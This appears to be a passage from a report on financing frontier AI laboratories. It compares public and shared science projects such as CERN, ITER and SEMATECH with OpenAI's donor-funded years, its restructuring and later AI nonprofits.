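The yearly vote also limits what a public laboratory can promise. US law generally forbids officials to sign contracts for money that Congress has not yet appropriated. The laboratory therefore could not easily match Anthropic's long-term commitments and might have to buy computing on short contracts at higher prices. Congress can avoid some of this by approving several years of money at once, as it did in 2022 for subsidies to chip factories.

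An agency whose funding depends on a yearly vote also has a reason to hide bad news. NASA kept its contractor's problems from the Senate, and Rezendes reported that the collider's managers had left some cost increases unrecorded for more than two years. The collider was an unclassified science project, so military secrecy does not explain those omissions.

### Rivals and deadlines

Spending on the Manhattan Project and on Apollo each reached 0.4% of national output when politicians feared a foreign enemy, and both projects had deadlines. Fear and deadlines help to explain the secrecy and the shortcuts. Without either, governments have usually paid less and waited longer. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, writes that the United States funded Apollo "like a race it had to win", and estimates that it spent about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to the first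 landing, compared with the roughly $105 billion it will have spent on Artemis, its current moon programme, by the same stage.

The collider had no fixed deadline and, after the Soviet Union collapsed, no hostile rival. GAO's *Superconducting Super Collider Cost and Schedule* (1993) reports that the project would bring no direct benefit to national security. The European physics laboratory CERN was planning a smaller collider, and Riordan thinks that fear of losing to Europe helped start the American project. Opponents later asked why American physicists did not join CERN instead and save the money. Members of Congress put a similar question to the Human Genome Project when Celera appeared. A friendly competitor may therefore weaken the case for public money, whereas a hostile one strengthens it.

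### What three famous projects leave out

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are cited so often because they succeeded. The Soviet Union also spent state money on a race to the moon. To save time and money, its engineers never test-fired their rocket's complete first stage on the ground, and all four launches failed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the publicly funded Human Brain Project spent €1 billion over ten years without reaching its goal of simulating a human brain. According to the Congressional Research Service, American energy research cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars between 1974 and 2008, more than Apollo, and has a poorer reputation.

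The Congressional Research Service thinks that the atomic bomb project and Apollo had two advantages over energy research. Each had one clear goal, and the government was the customer, so nobody had to sell the result. A government AI laboratory could have both advantages if it built a single model for official use. A laboratory meant to stay at the frontier would be more like energy research, because its goal would change with every new model and it would have to compete with companies for users.

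A larger sample gives a better idea of ordinary overruns. Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl (2002) studied 258 transport projects. About nine in ten cost more than the estimate made when the decision to build was taken, and the average overrun was 28% after adjusting for inflation. Flyvbjerg's later book with Dan Gardner, *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), draws on more than 16,000 projects of many kinds, of which 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule.

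| Project | Estimate at approval | Final cost or last estimate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $0.4 billion | $2.2 billion | 450% |
| Apollo | $20 billion | $25.8 billion | 29% |
| Super Collider | $5.3 billion | Over $11 billion | Over 108% |

These increases include inflation, so they look somewhat worse than they would by Flyvbjerg's method. Even so, Apollo's overrun was close to the average for transport projects, because Webb had padded the estimate, and the collider's was in the range of nuclear power stations, which overran by 120% on average in the 2023 book. Flyvbjerg's figures probably understate the risk to a public funder, because they mostly cover finished projects and so would leave out the collider.

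Solar farms, which are made of thousands of identical panels, went over budget by only 1% on average. An AI data centre also consists largely of identical units, so a government could probably estimate the cost of its chips and servers fairly well. The cost of research would be much harder to estimate, and research takes up most of a frontier laboratory's R&D compute.

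## Case histories of shared and donated science: CERN, ITER, SEMATECH and large telescopes

European governments have shared the cost of CERN since 1954, seven partners are building the ITER fusion reactor in France, and rival American chip companies paid into SEMATECH, a joint research centre, in the 1980s. Rich donors have also paid for some of the largest scientific instruments, including telescopes. Each project needed funders willing to pay for something that others would use. The Superconducting Super Collider, by contrast, attracted almost no foreign money.

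### Free riding and its remedies

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser asked why the United States paid so much of the cost of NATO. Defence against a common enemy protects every ally, whoever pays for it, but each government considers only its own benefit when it decides what to spend. Economists use the term free riding for enjoying a shared benefit while others pay for it.

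Suppose one large country and five small ones want a joint laboratory. The large country would get half of the benefit and each small country a tenth.

| Spending | Worth to all six | Worth to the large country | Worth to each small country |
|---|---|---|---|
| First billion | 6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Third | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Fifth | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

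Together the countries should spend four billion, because the fourth billion is worth more than it costs and the fifth is not. If each country decides alone, the large one pays for three billion and the small ones pay nothing, since even the first billion is worth only 0.6 billion to any of them. The laboratory is then too small, and the large country pays for all of it. Olson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in NATO, where the larger members tended to spend a bigger share of national income on defence.

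Fixed percentages solve the problem in the example. If each country pays a share of every billion equal to its share of the benefit, the fourth billion costs the large country 0.5 and brings it 0.75, and it costs a small country 0.1 and brings it 0.15. All six vote for the fourth billion and against the fifth. Governments cannot measure each other's benefits, though, so they usually divide the bill in proportion to national income, which suits rich countries with many physicists better than rich countries with few.

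Governments can also pay members back in contracts. An order for magnets goes to a single firm, while the resulting discovery is open to everyone. *On the Economic Theory of Alliances* (1975) extended the original theory by arguing that some defence spending brings benefits that a country can divide up or deny to others. The European Space Agency aims to give each member's firms contracts in proportion to what that member pays. Doing so can raise prices. If the cheapest supplier charges 80 and a firm in a country that is owed work charges 100, the partners pay an extra 20 to keep that country content, which makes sense only if its contribution is worth more than the accumulated extras.

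### CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN, which runs particle accelerators on the Franco-Swiss border. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) includes several rules that discourage free riding. Every three years the governing Council sets each member's share of contributions according to its average net national income, and it may cap the share any one country pays. A country that joins late owes an extra payment towards equipment the others have already bought, so it gains less by waiting. A country that falls about two years behind with its payments loses its vote. A government that gave notice of withdrawal in March 2027 would still owe contributions until the end of 2028.

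Each CERN member has one vote, however much it pays. The yearly budget needs approval from two-thirds of the members voting, and a new programme needs approval from two-thirds of all members, so no single parliament can cancel a CERN project the way Congress cancelled the Super Collider. The largest payers still have influence. When the Council approved the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring in which protons collide, it also cut CERN's budget by 900 million Swiss francs, and Germany pressed hardest for the cut.

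CERN's convention bars work "for military requirements" and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. Member states may still withhold information related to their own security. Countries that pay nothing can read everything CERN publishes, and the members accept this, perhaps because they keep the votes and many of the jobs and contracts. Particle physics has few dangerous uses, so anyone who wants to copy CERN for AI, as several proposals do, would have to decide whether the publication rule should also cover a model's weights.

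### Paying for the Large Hadron Collider

The 1996 budget for the LHC was 2.6 billion francs, with no contingency fund. In September 2001 CERN's managers admitted that they would need 850 million more. Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001) lists unplanned magnet prototypes (150 million), magnet assembly (180 million), outside contractors (150 million), a computing network (120 million) and trouble digging a cavern for one of the detectors (70 million). Countries outside CERN had also paid 50 million less than the managers had expected. Luciano Maiani, the director general, argued that only 480 million of the increase belonged to the original LHC budget, an overrun of about 18%.

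CERN's members responded coolly to a request for 4% more money. An outside committee blamed the managers, and CERN found the money mostly within its existing budget. According to Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002), it cut other experiments, arranged to shut two older accelerators for at least a year, and spread the payments until 2010. Maiani had ruled out slowing the project to save money, but delays in industry had pushed the start back two years, to 2007. CERN's budget constraint was much harder than the ones Kornai observed in socialist factories, but much of the burden fell on physicists who worked on other things. Michel Spiro, a member of CERN's scientific policy committee, found it "a bit frightening" that such a creative laboratory would concentrate on one project until 2010.

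In December 2002 the European Investment Bank, the European Union's long-term lender, lent CERN €300 million for the last phase of building the LHC and for the instruments that record collisions. CERN (2002) stated that its Council had foreseen a loan when it approved the LHC in 1996, so the loan was not purely a rescue. However, Times Higher Education reported it alongside CERN's admission of financial trouble and its search for short-term loans from commercial banks. CERN would repay the loan from its members' later contributions, so it changed when they paid but not how much. The bank took little risk because a treaty obliged governments to pay whether or not the collider discovered anything. The debt also gave CERN's managers no reason to gamble, unlike the owners in Jensen and Meckling's model, because no one at CERN could keep the winnings. In 2016 the bank approved another loan, of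 about $258 million, towards an upgrade whose cost Early Warning System's *CERN* gives as $980 million.

According to CERN, its share of building the LHC cost 6.5 billion Swiss francs, including staff, detectors and computing. Operating the collider cost about 1.1 billion francs a year from 2009 to 2012. At that rate, six years of operation would cost about as much as CERN's share of construction.

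### The accident of 2008

On September 19, 2008, nine days after protons first went round the Large Hadron Collider, an electrical connection between two magnets failed. The liquid helium that keeps the magnets cold enough to work escaped, and the pressure tore magnets from their supports. Nobody was in danger, according to CERN. *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (CERN, 2008) reports that engineers had designed the safety valves for smaller leaks. They decided to remove 53 magnets, lay about 160 kilometres of cable for a system to detect bad connections, and eventually enlarge the openings for escaping helium 40-fold, enough to handle a leak twice as large as the one in September.

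The repairs and new safety systems cost about 40 million francs, or 0.6% of the construction cost, excluding staff pay. According to Associated Press' *Restart of Large Hadron Collider now November* (2009), the money came from CERN's budget. Collisions began 14 months after the accident, on November 23, 2009. While checking the ring, engineers had found a second weakness, in the copper that carries the current if a magnet warms up. They repaired the worst cases and limited each beam to 3.5 teraelectronvolts, half the energy the machine was designed for. In CERN Courier's *Collisions to start at 3.5 TeV* (2009), the new director general, Rolf Heuer, said he wanted the operators to gain experience running the machine safely.

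The delay gave a rival American accelerator, the Tevatron, more time to look for some of the same particles, and it left young physicists waiting for results to publish. Physics Today's *Mostly recovered, the LHC readies for restart* (2009) reports that CERN would spend an extra €15 million on electricity to run through the winter, when it normally stops. But CERN did not hurry to full energy. It found the Higgs boson, the particle it most wanted to find, in July 2012 at little more than half the design energy, and then closed the machine for 22 months of further work.

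CERN had its own reason to be careful, because a second accident would have wrecked its machine, and a company with valuable equipment might also have been careful. The funding mattered because the members kept paying during the repair, and CERN had no loan coming due that it could repay only by producing collisions. This corresponds to the case in the earlier model of a laboratory that must refinance while it tests in which the money is certain to arrive.

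### ITER

ITER is an experimental reactor meant to release 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States are building it in southern France. Europe, as host, bears about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each, mostly by delivering finished components instead of cash. In return for its 9%, a member gets access to all of the project's technology.

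ITER's original budget was $5 billion, according to Lynch (2024), *Major Delays for World's Largest Nuclear Fusion Project*. Dalton (2024), in *New Schedule For Delayed Fusion Project Sees Initial Operation In 2035*, called it a €20 billion project, and ITER's managers then asked for another €5 billion. Nobody knows the true total, because each government pays its own factories at its own prices (IFPiLM, *ITER's new project baseline*). In 2018 the US Department of Energy estimated the total at $65 billion, about three times the figure ITER's managers were using.

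| Plan made in | First operation | Full magnetic energy | Operation with fusion fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | – | – |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2033 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2036 | 2039 |

ITER's last delay is shorter than the move from 2025 to 2034 suggests. According to ITER (2024), the operation planned for 2025 was a brief, low-energy test with little scientific value, whereas the machine that starts in 2034 will be more complete and will do 27 months of research. Its first use of the fuel it is designed for, a mixture of deuterium and tritium, slipped by four years.

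Becoulet, a senior ITER scientist, listed the causes as late deliveries, poor quality, difficulties with the regulator, Covid and unrealistic plans. Several of these follow from how the members share the work. Each wanted its own industry to learn how to build fusion reactors, so they divided even single components between countries. European firms make five of the nine sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that holds the fuel, and Korean firms make four. The sections have to fit together, and if each independently had an 80% chance of arriving on time and to specification, the chance that all nine would do so is only 13%.

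A member that delivers late pays for its own extra work but not for the idle staff and equipment in France, so most of the cost of its delay falls on the other members. This is another form of free riding, through lateness instead of underpayment. The director general cannot easily buy the part elsewhere, because the budget went to the member's factory, and cannot dismiss a member government. When a section arrives with the wrong dimensions, the engineers in France, the responsible member and the factory have to agree on who repairs it. ITER was still reorganising in 2023 to set clear lines of responsibility.

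Changing ITER's plan is also slow. In June 2024 the governing council accepted the new schedule only as a "working reference", according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. A year later Barabaschi (2025), the director general, wrote that the council had signalled approval of the schedule and of costs up to 2028, but that member governments still had to agree to the costs. He also reported that the project was performing better than ever against its schedule and budget.

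ITER's safety record owes more to its location in France than to its funders. In 2022 France's nuclear regulator withheld permission to weld the vacuum vessel together, and ITER spent time and money satisfying the regulator without any funder having to insist.

### SEMATECH

In 1987, when Japanese firms were taking over the world market for memory chips, 14 American chip companies formed SEMATECH, a consortium to improve manufacturing methods. The Department of Defense matched their contributions with up to $100 million a year. Each company paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, so a company with sales of $20 million would have paid 5% and one with $5 billion only 0.3%. Small firms such as Cypress Semiconductor complained and stayed out.

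SEMATECH's members shared what they knew about equipment, factory design and finding defects. More than half of its 400 technical staff were on loan from the members, and executives thought this exchange of people was the best way to spread the knowledge. SEMATECH did not design or sell chips, so each company kept its products to itself. At first, firms that developed machines with SEMATECH's help could not sell them to non-members for a year, and only members could license its discoveries for two years. After protests, SEMATECH dropped both rules by the early 1990s, but members could still get new machines six to nine months before others. It turned away the American subsidiaries of Hitachi and NEC.

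Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, give two reasons for such a consortium. Companies might use it to commit one another to research that benefits the whole industry but that each would otherwise leave to the others, in which case members should spend more. Or they might use it to avoid repeating the same work, in which case they should spend less. For example, if 14 firms would each spend $10 million testing the same machine, but SEMATECH tests it once and the government pays half, each firm pays about $0.4 million.

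Irwin and Klenow compared SEMATECH members with other chip companies from 1970 to 1993, allowing for lasting differences between firms and for good and bad years. Membership lowered companies' research spending by about 1.4% of sales, or $300 million a year in total. That spending includes about $100 million in dues, so members seem to have cut research in their own laboratories by roughly $400 million, twice SEMATECH's budget. If the work they cut was mostly duplication, they learned as much while spending less. Irwin and Klenow thought that companies had strong reasons to share research this way without a subsidy.

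The estimate is shaky, partly because the sample included only six of the 14 members. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, reran the same data and reproduced some of the published numbers but failed to reproduce many others. One estimated effect shrank from about one percentage point to 0.01 percentage points. When they added more firms and data up to 1998, their results still pointed to some fall in members' spending but varied widely.

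Flamm and Wang also dispute the conclusion about subsidies. Suppose two companies each need $6 million of preliminary research before a private project that costs $5 million and earns $10 million. Alone, each would spend $11 million to earn $10 million, so neither starts. If they share the preliminary work, each spends $8 million and both go ahead, which raises total research from nothing to $16 million. After the federal money ended in 1996, SEMATECH's members kept paying, and paid more than before, which may be the best evidence that it was useful.

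Chip companies could share manufacturing methods because they competed mainly on design. AI laboratories would find it harder to separate what they share from what they compete on, since much of their advantage lies in knowing which training methods work. But most of their R&D compute goes to experiments, and where rivals run the same experiments, they could save more by pooling them than by sharing one final training run.

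SEMATECH is also a rare case in which a funder set aside money for safety. After pressure from labour and environmental groups, Congress reserved about $10 million of the federal contribution in 1992 for less toxic ways of making chips.

### What donors paid for and what they left to others

In 1928 a Rockefeller charity, the International Education Board, gave the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) $6 million for a telescope with a five-metre mirror on Palomar Mountain. The gift paid for the telescope, but Caltech had to find the money to run it. The telescope opened in 1948, after a war and years of work on the mirror. An equity investor would have had no reason to wait twenty years for discoveries that could not be sold. The discoveries were public, but for decades regular use of the telescope went to astronomers from Caltech and its partner, the Carnegie Institution. Others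 had to wait for the US government to build a national observatory in Arizona that allocated observing time on merit.

In 1940 the Rockefeller Foundation gave the physicist Ernest Lawrence $1.15 million to build a giant cyclotron, a circular accelerator, at the University of California. The United States entered the war before he finished it. The Manhattan Project used the cyclotron's magnet to develop one of its methods of enriching uranium, and Army money helped complete the machine in 1946. A grant for peaceful research had therefore also supplied equipment for the bomb. Conditions attached to a gift are unlikely to bind a government that badly wants the result.

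CERN relied almost entirely on governments for funding until December 2025, when the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's fund, John Elkann and Xavier Niel pledged about €860 million towards its proposed next machine, a 91-kilometre ring called the Future Circular Collider. CERN describes the pledges as potential contributions to construction that depend on the member states' approval, and it expects a decision around 2028. Heise's *CERN Council Decides on Strategy Update* puts the first phase at €16 billion, so the donors would cover about 5%. Briefly's *What a $1-billion pledge means for CERN's ambitious supercollider plans* quotes a description of the pledges as "no-strings-attached". CERN's convention forbids gifts whose conditions conflict with its purposes, and the Council reviews the agreements.

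Even without conditions, a gift can affect the choice of project by making the collider slightly cheaper for members, an advantage that rival proposals without donors lack. Members who approve the collider then have to find the other 95% and later pay to run it.

Donors probably prefer to fund construction because it ends and leaves something that can carry their name. The LHC's annual running costs were about 17% of its construction cost. Epoch AI estimates that the figure for an AI data centre is only about 2%, excluding the cost of researchers. But chips soon become obsolete, while a telescope mirror lasts for generations, so a donor who paid only for a laboratory's first computers would keep it at the frontier for just a few years.

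### Speed of decisions

| Case | Who has to agree to a major change | Effect on the schedule | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Two-thirds of the member states | Start moved by two years, then 14 months of repairs | Everyone |
| ITER | Seven members and their capitals | Fusion fuel moved from 2035 to 2039 | All members |
| SEMATECH | The member companies | Changed direction within about three years, and three members left | Members first, others later |
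| Palomar | The donor and Caltech | Twenty years from gift to opening | Readers of the papers, with the telescope largely reserved for two institutions |

The European Investment Bank's loan came fifteen months after CERN admitted that the LHC was over budget. The delay did little harm because the machine would run for decades. At the growth rate that Cottier and colleagues measured, the cost of a frontier training run triples in fifteen months, so a consortium that took that long to agree on extra money could find that its plan no longer reached the frontier. CERN's members are also slow to agree on new projects because they expect to live with them for thirty years, much longer than anyone expects to use an AI model.

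CERN separates decisions about money from decisions about running the machine. Its convention gives the director general executive authority and bars staff from taking instructions from any government. When Heuer announced that the LHC would restart at half energy, the members did not have to renegotiate its budget first. An AI consortium could likewise leave the release of each model to its director. Its members would then need to agree on several years of funding in advance, and the director would need to be able to refuse a government that wanted a model sooner.

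## AI laboratories paid for by donors

OpenAI's founders set up the laboratory as a charity in December 2015 and announced $1 billion in pledges. Donors gave less than a seventh of that in cash, and within four years OpenAI was selling equity. Other AI laboratories still rely on donors, but none of them trains frontier models.

### OpenAI's years as a charity

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, had planned to raise $100 million. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, suggested $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide, according to an email that OpenAI (2024) published after he sued it. Some of the money at the start was debt. The charity's application for tax exemption lists a $10 million loan from Altman, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

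The tax filings of OpenAI's charity, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, record $130.5 million in gifts for 2016–2019, or $133.2 million with 2020 included. OpenAI (2024) put the total at $137 million, less than a third of it from Musk. Musk testified that he gave $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Altman testified that Musk gave 28% of the charity's funding, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. Together, the two figures imply a total of about $136 million. The founders therefore raised more than they had first planned, but only about 13% of what they announced.

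| Year | Gifts | Spending | Salaries | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $6.7 million | $2.6 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $14.6 million | $7.1 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $13.2 million | $2.2 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | – | $30.8 million |

The share of the charity's spending that went to salaries fell from 59% in 2016 to 26% in 2018, while other costs, which include computing, grew about eightfold. At the end of 2018 its net assets would have covered about two weeks of spending. In 2019 most of its staff and costs moved to a new company.

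In addition to cash gifts, OpenAI received computing credits and discounts worth $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses. These totaled over $100 million, so shareholder-owned companies, including the rival OpenAI had been founded to counter, Google, paid for a large part of the charity's research.

### From ideas to computers

In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk that large computer clusters helped but mattered less than the ideas of top people. By June 2017 he thought that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. In the emails, which OpenAI (2024) published in another reply to Musk, he explained the change. Previously a laboratory could use a large cluster only to run many experiments side by side, so a university could compete with Google. New methods let hundreds of chips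 work on one experiment, and Sutskever estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger.

In July 2017 Sutskever proposed going from 600 specialised chips to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. Donors gave $33.2 million that year, enough to pay for this step. But Sutskever expected hardware spending to rise exponentially every year, possibly to nearly $10 billion in all, and estimated that one of Google's research groups already had about 100,000 chips. In the same month, Brockman sketched a plan for the lab to operate as a charity until the end of 2017, as a company from 2018, and eventually as a government project, with question marks for the date.

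In August 2017 OpenAI's software beat top professionals at a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step, and the founders began to negotiate over forming a company. Musk, who had promised as a donor to make up any shortfall, now wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. He withheld funding during the talks, and Reid Hoffman, another donor, covered salaries in the meantime. Congress could also stop funding the Super Collider through its yearly vote, but a donor can stop paying without anyone else's agreement.

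Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, and Altman and Brockman then looked for other donors. Altman testified that they raised about $50 million, which was not nearly enough, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). In December 2018, Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

These emails were evidence in the spring 2026 trial in Oakland of Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (AM 870 The Answer, 2026) and *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios, 2026) report that Sutskever told the jury that "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer", and that Altman argued that only a company could have raised the money. On May 18 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed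 the claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit* (Goldman, 2026) notes that the jurors did not rule on the merits and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The court therefore did not decide whether a charity could have done the work. The testimony came from people with billions of dollars at stake. The emails are better evidence because they predate the dispute, although OpenAI chose which ones to post.

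### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a company that its charity would control, with a cap on what investors and staff could earn. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money. The charity would get any value above the caps, but the company might never make enough to reach them. If the first investors had put in $100 million, for example, they would have had to collect $10 billion before their cap took effect.

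OpenAI's first round raised over $100 million. Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year and eventually $13 billion, about 95 times all the cash gifts. The investment was risky, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that most people at Microsoft were very skeptical of OpenAI's claims.

Equity probably made OpenAI hurry towards products. By its own account, it had to show investors by 2020 that its technology could earn money, "So we built our first product." As a charity, OpenAI had no products to sell, but it was still in a hurry. In 2016 Musk urged the team to achieve something significant within six to nine months to attract talented people, and Sutskever's 2017 plan included having the best AI results each year among its goals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a donor who badly wants a particular rival to lose increases the danger just as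 an investor might.

OpenAI's publishing changed gradually over the same years. As a charity, it released research papers and free software for training game-playing programs. In February 2019, a month before it announced the company, it withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released the model in stages, finishing in November. In 2020 it described GPT-3 in a long paper but sold access instead of releasing the weights. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it left out the model's size, data and training method, citing both competition and safety. It published open weights again in 2025, for two smaller models.

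The new investors surely account for some of OpenAI's move away from openness, since free weights cut into sales. But soon after the launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup". The charity's 2018 charter also predicted that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. A donor-funded OpenAI might have published GPT-4's training method and still kept its weights private.

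### What the OpenAI Foundation controls

In November 2023, the charity's directors dismissed Altman as the company's chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman came back within days on condition that the old board left. The directors had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but the company depended on staff who held shares in it and whom Microsoft was ready to hire.

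In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the caps on investors' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the ordinary shares, then worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft received roughly 27% and staff and other investors 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. In exchange, it gave up its claim to all returns above the caps, and it now has a claim to about a quarter of all returns, including those below the old caps. If OpenAI has issued no new shares since then except those sold in its 2026 round, the Foundation now owns about 22%, worth some $190 billion.

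The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Its safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring, also describes this power. The finished-model example from the economic models suggests that this arrangement could work. When rivals move fast, testing first costs the owners a combined $1.05 billion on average, and a 26% holder bears $0.27 billion of that. Testing also lowers the average harm to outsiders by a quarter of H, the harm that a failure would do to them. A foundation that counted that harm in full would insist on tests if H exceeded about $1.1 billion.

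Much the same people govern the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees. Under the 2025 terms, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also joined the company's board, and a second director was due to leave the company's board within a year. Altman runs both organisations. Asked in court about his power to fire himself, he eventually answered, "I have no present intent of doing so." Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the charity before March 2026, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. A safety committee without its own staff would have to rely on the company's tests to decide whether to overrule the company.

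### The Allen Institute for AI

Paul Allen founded the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle in 2014. It has about 200 staff and still gets much of its money from a fund set up with Allen's fortune. It makes fully open models, most notably the Olmo family of language models.

Olmo has never been close to the frontier. Nathan Lambert, who helped to lead the work, admits in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the models were far behind even others of the same size. But his team named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method that much of the industry now uses, and graduate students build their own experiments on Olmo. According to Ai2, independent researchers have used its published materials to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge. A laboratory that publishes everything lets outsiders do safety research that it doesn't have to fund.

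Lambert writes that the team at Ai2, which is funded by donors, was too slow to react to reasoning models. The team had hoped to release Olmo 3 by July 2025 but released it in November. Ai2 had no investors waiting for revenue, but the delay does not seem to have come from extra safety tests.

Ali Farhadi resigned as chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI in March 2026. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, which is "really hard" to do in a nonprofit, and that the board had to weigh whether keeping pace with technology giants was the best use of donations. The institute's main funder had switched from funding an annual budget to considering proposals, which makes it harder to plan a long series of models. At least ten staff members joined Microsoft.

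Ai2 still trains models. Its programmes for 2026 were fully funded, and it has a five-year grant from the US government and Nvidia for scientific models. On November 30, 2026, it began a week of four releases with Olmicro, five small language models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters that share one design. The largest has less than a tenth of the parameters of the biggest Olmo 3. Ai2 published copies of the models saved throughout training, along with code and logs, so that researchers can see when an ability appears, go back to an earlier copy and try a different recipe. Companies have little commercial reason to make a set of models like this, and making one costs a small fraction of what a frontier training run does.

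### Laboratories that chose narrower work

EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as a group of volunteers, spends under $3 million a year. In 2022 it trained a language model of 20 billion parameters on computers lent by a cloud company, when hardly anyone published the weights of models that large. As companies began to release larger models, it turned to studying how models learn. Ai2 intended Olmicro as a successor to EleutherAI's 2023 Pythia suite.

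Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded LawZero in 2025 with about $30 million from donors. It aims to build an AI that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own, and that could check whether another AI's proposed action is dangerous. Bengio objects to how companies build AI agents, so copying a frontier model would defeat LawZero's purpose.

Current AI aims to offer the public a free alternative to the large companies' AI models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, reports that it has $400 million in commitments and that its backers include France, Google DeepMind and the software company Salesforce, so it is as much a consortium as a charity. The commitments would pay for less than half of a billion-dollar training run. Anthropic spent about $400 million on compute every four days in the third quarter of 2026.

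### Money, salaries and judgment

A shortage of money best explains why OpenAI stopped relying on donations. The laboratory had the staff, the ambition and a plan for the chips, but the plan required billions of dollars, and its leaders gave up on raising that much from donors. Microsoft's investment then had the effect they had predicted.

Salaries are a weaker explanation for OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he turned down $6 million a year at Google (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026), and the charity paid him $1.9 million in 2016 and less after that. Some excellent researchers would evidently work for a third of their market pay. That pay has since risen, largely because of equity. Sutskever now estimates that his OpenAI shares are worth about $7 billion. Lambert, who also came close to leaving for industry, writes of colleagues who get offers they cannot refuse for their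 families' sake. A donor who bought enough chips for a frontier laboratory today might still struggle to staff it, though nobody has tried.

At Ai2, the board's judgment seems to have mattered more. The institute had money for its 2026 programmes and a researcher in charge who wanted to work at a larger scale, but its chair doubted that this was the best use of donations. That doubt is reasonable, because another model slightly behind the leaders adds little to what the public can already use, while few others supply fully open small models. But the judgment depends on cost. Ai2's board would probably pay for a frontier run if it cost $10 million, so a shortage of money partly explains the decision.

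### Whether foundations could pay

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued the opposite to Altman, pointing out that Stanford had raised $3 billion. Altman replied, "I do not believe I could get $200 billion into a nonprofit". This did not quite answer Molo's point, because Altman was referring to the value of the Foundation's shares, whereas in 2018 OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year to spend.

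*OpenAI completed restructuring* puts the Gates Foundation's endowment at $86 billion. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which for Gates is $4.3 billion. That would cover four training runs at $1 billion each, or most of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The foundation could therefore nearly have matched the leading laboratory's spending on R&D compute that year, if it had given up its work on global health and education. It could not do so now. If two-thirds of Anthropic's recent compute bill goes on research, that is about $26 billion a year. At that rate the whole Gates endowment would last a little over three years, or about nineteen months if spending kept growing fourfold a year.

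For several years, donors had enough money to fund frontier AI training but chose not to. Many had good reasons, since a gift for vaccines is far more certain to save lives.

The largest new donors may be people who became rich from AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes a possible $40 billion a year in giving that depends on two stock market listings. That would more than cover Anthropic's present research computing. So far, such donors have mostly paid for work that the companies neglect, such as a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. According to Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, the OpenAI Foundation has likewise committed its first $25 billion to health and to protection against AI's risks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation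 Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* notes that most of the Foundation's wealth exists only on paper. To spend it, the Foundation has to find investors who want OpenAI's shares, and using the proceeds to build a rival laboratory would lower the value of the shares it still had to sell.

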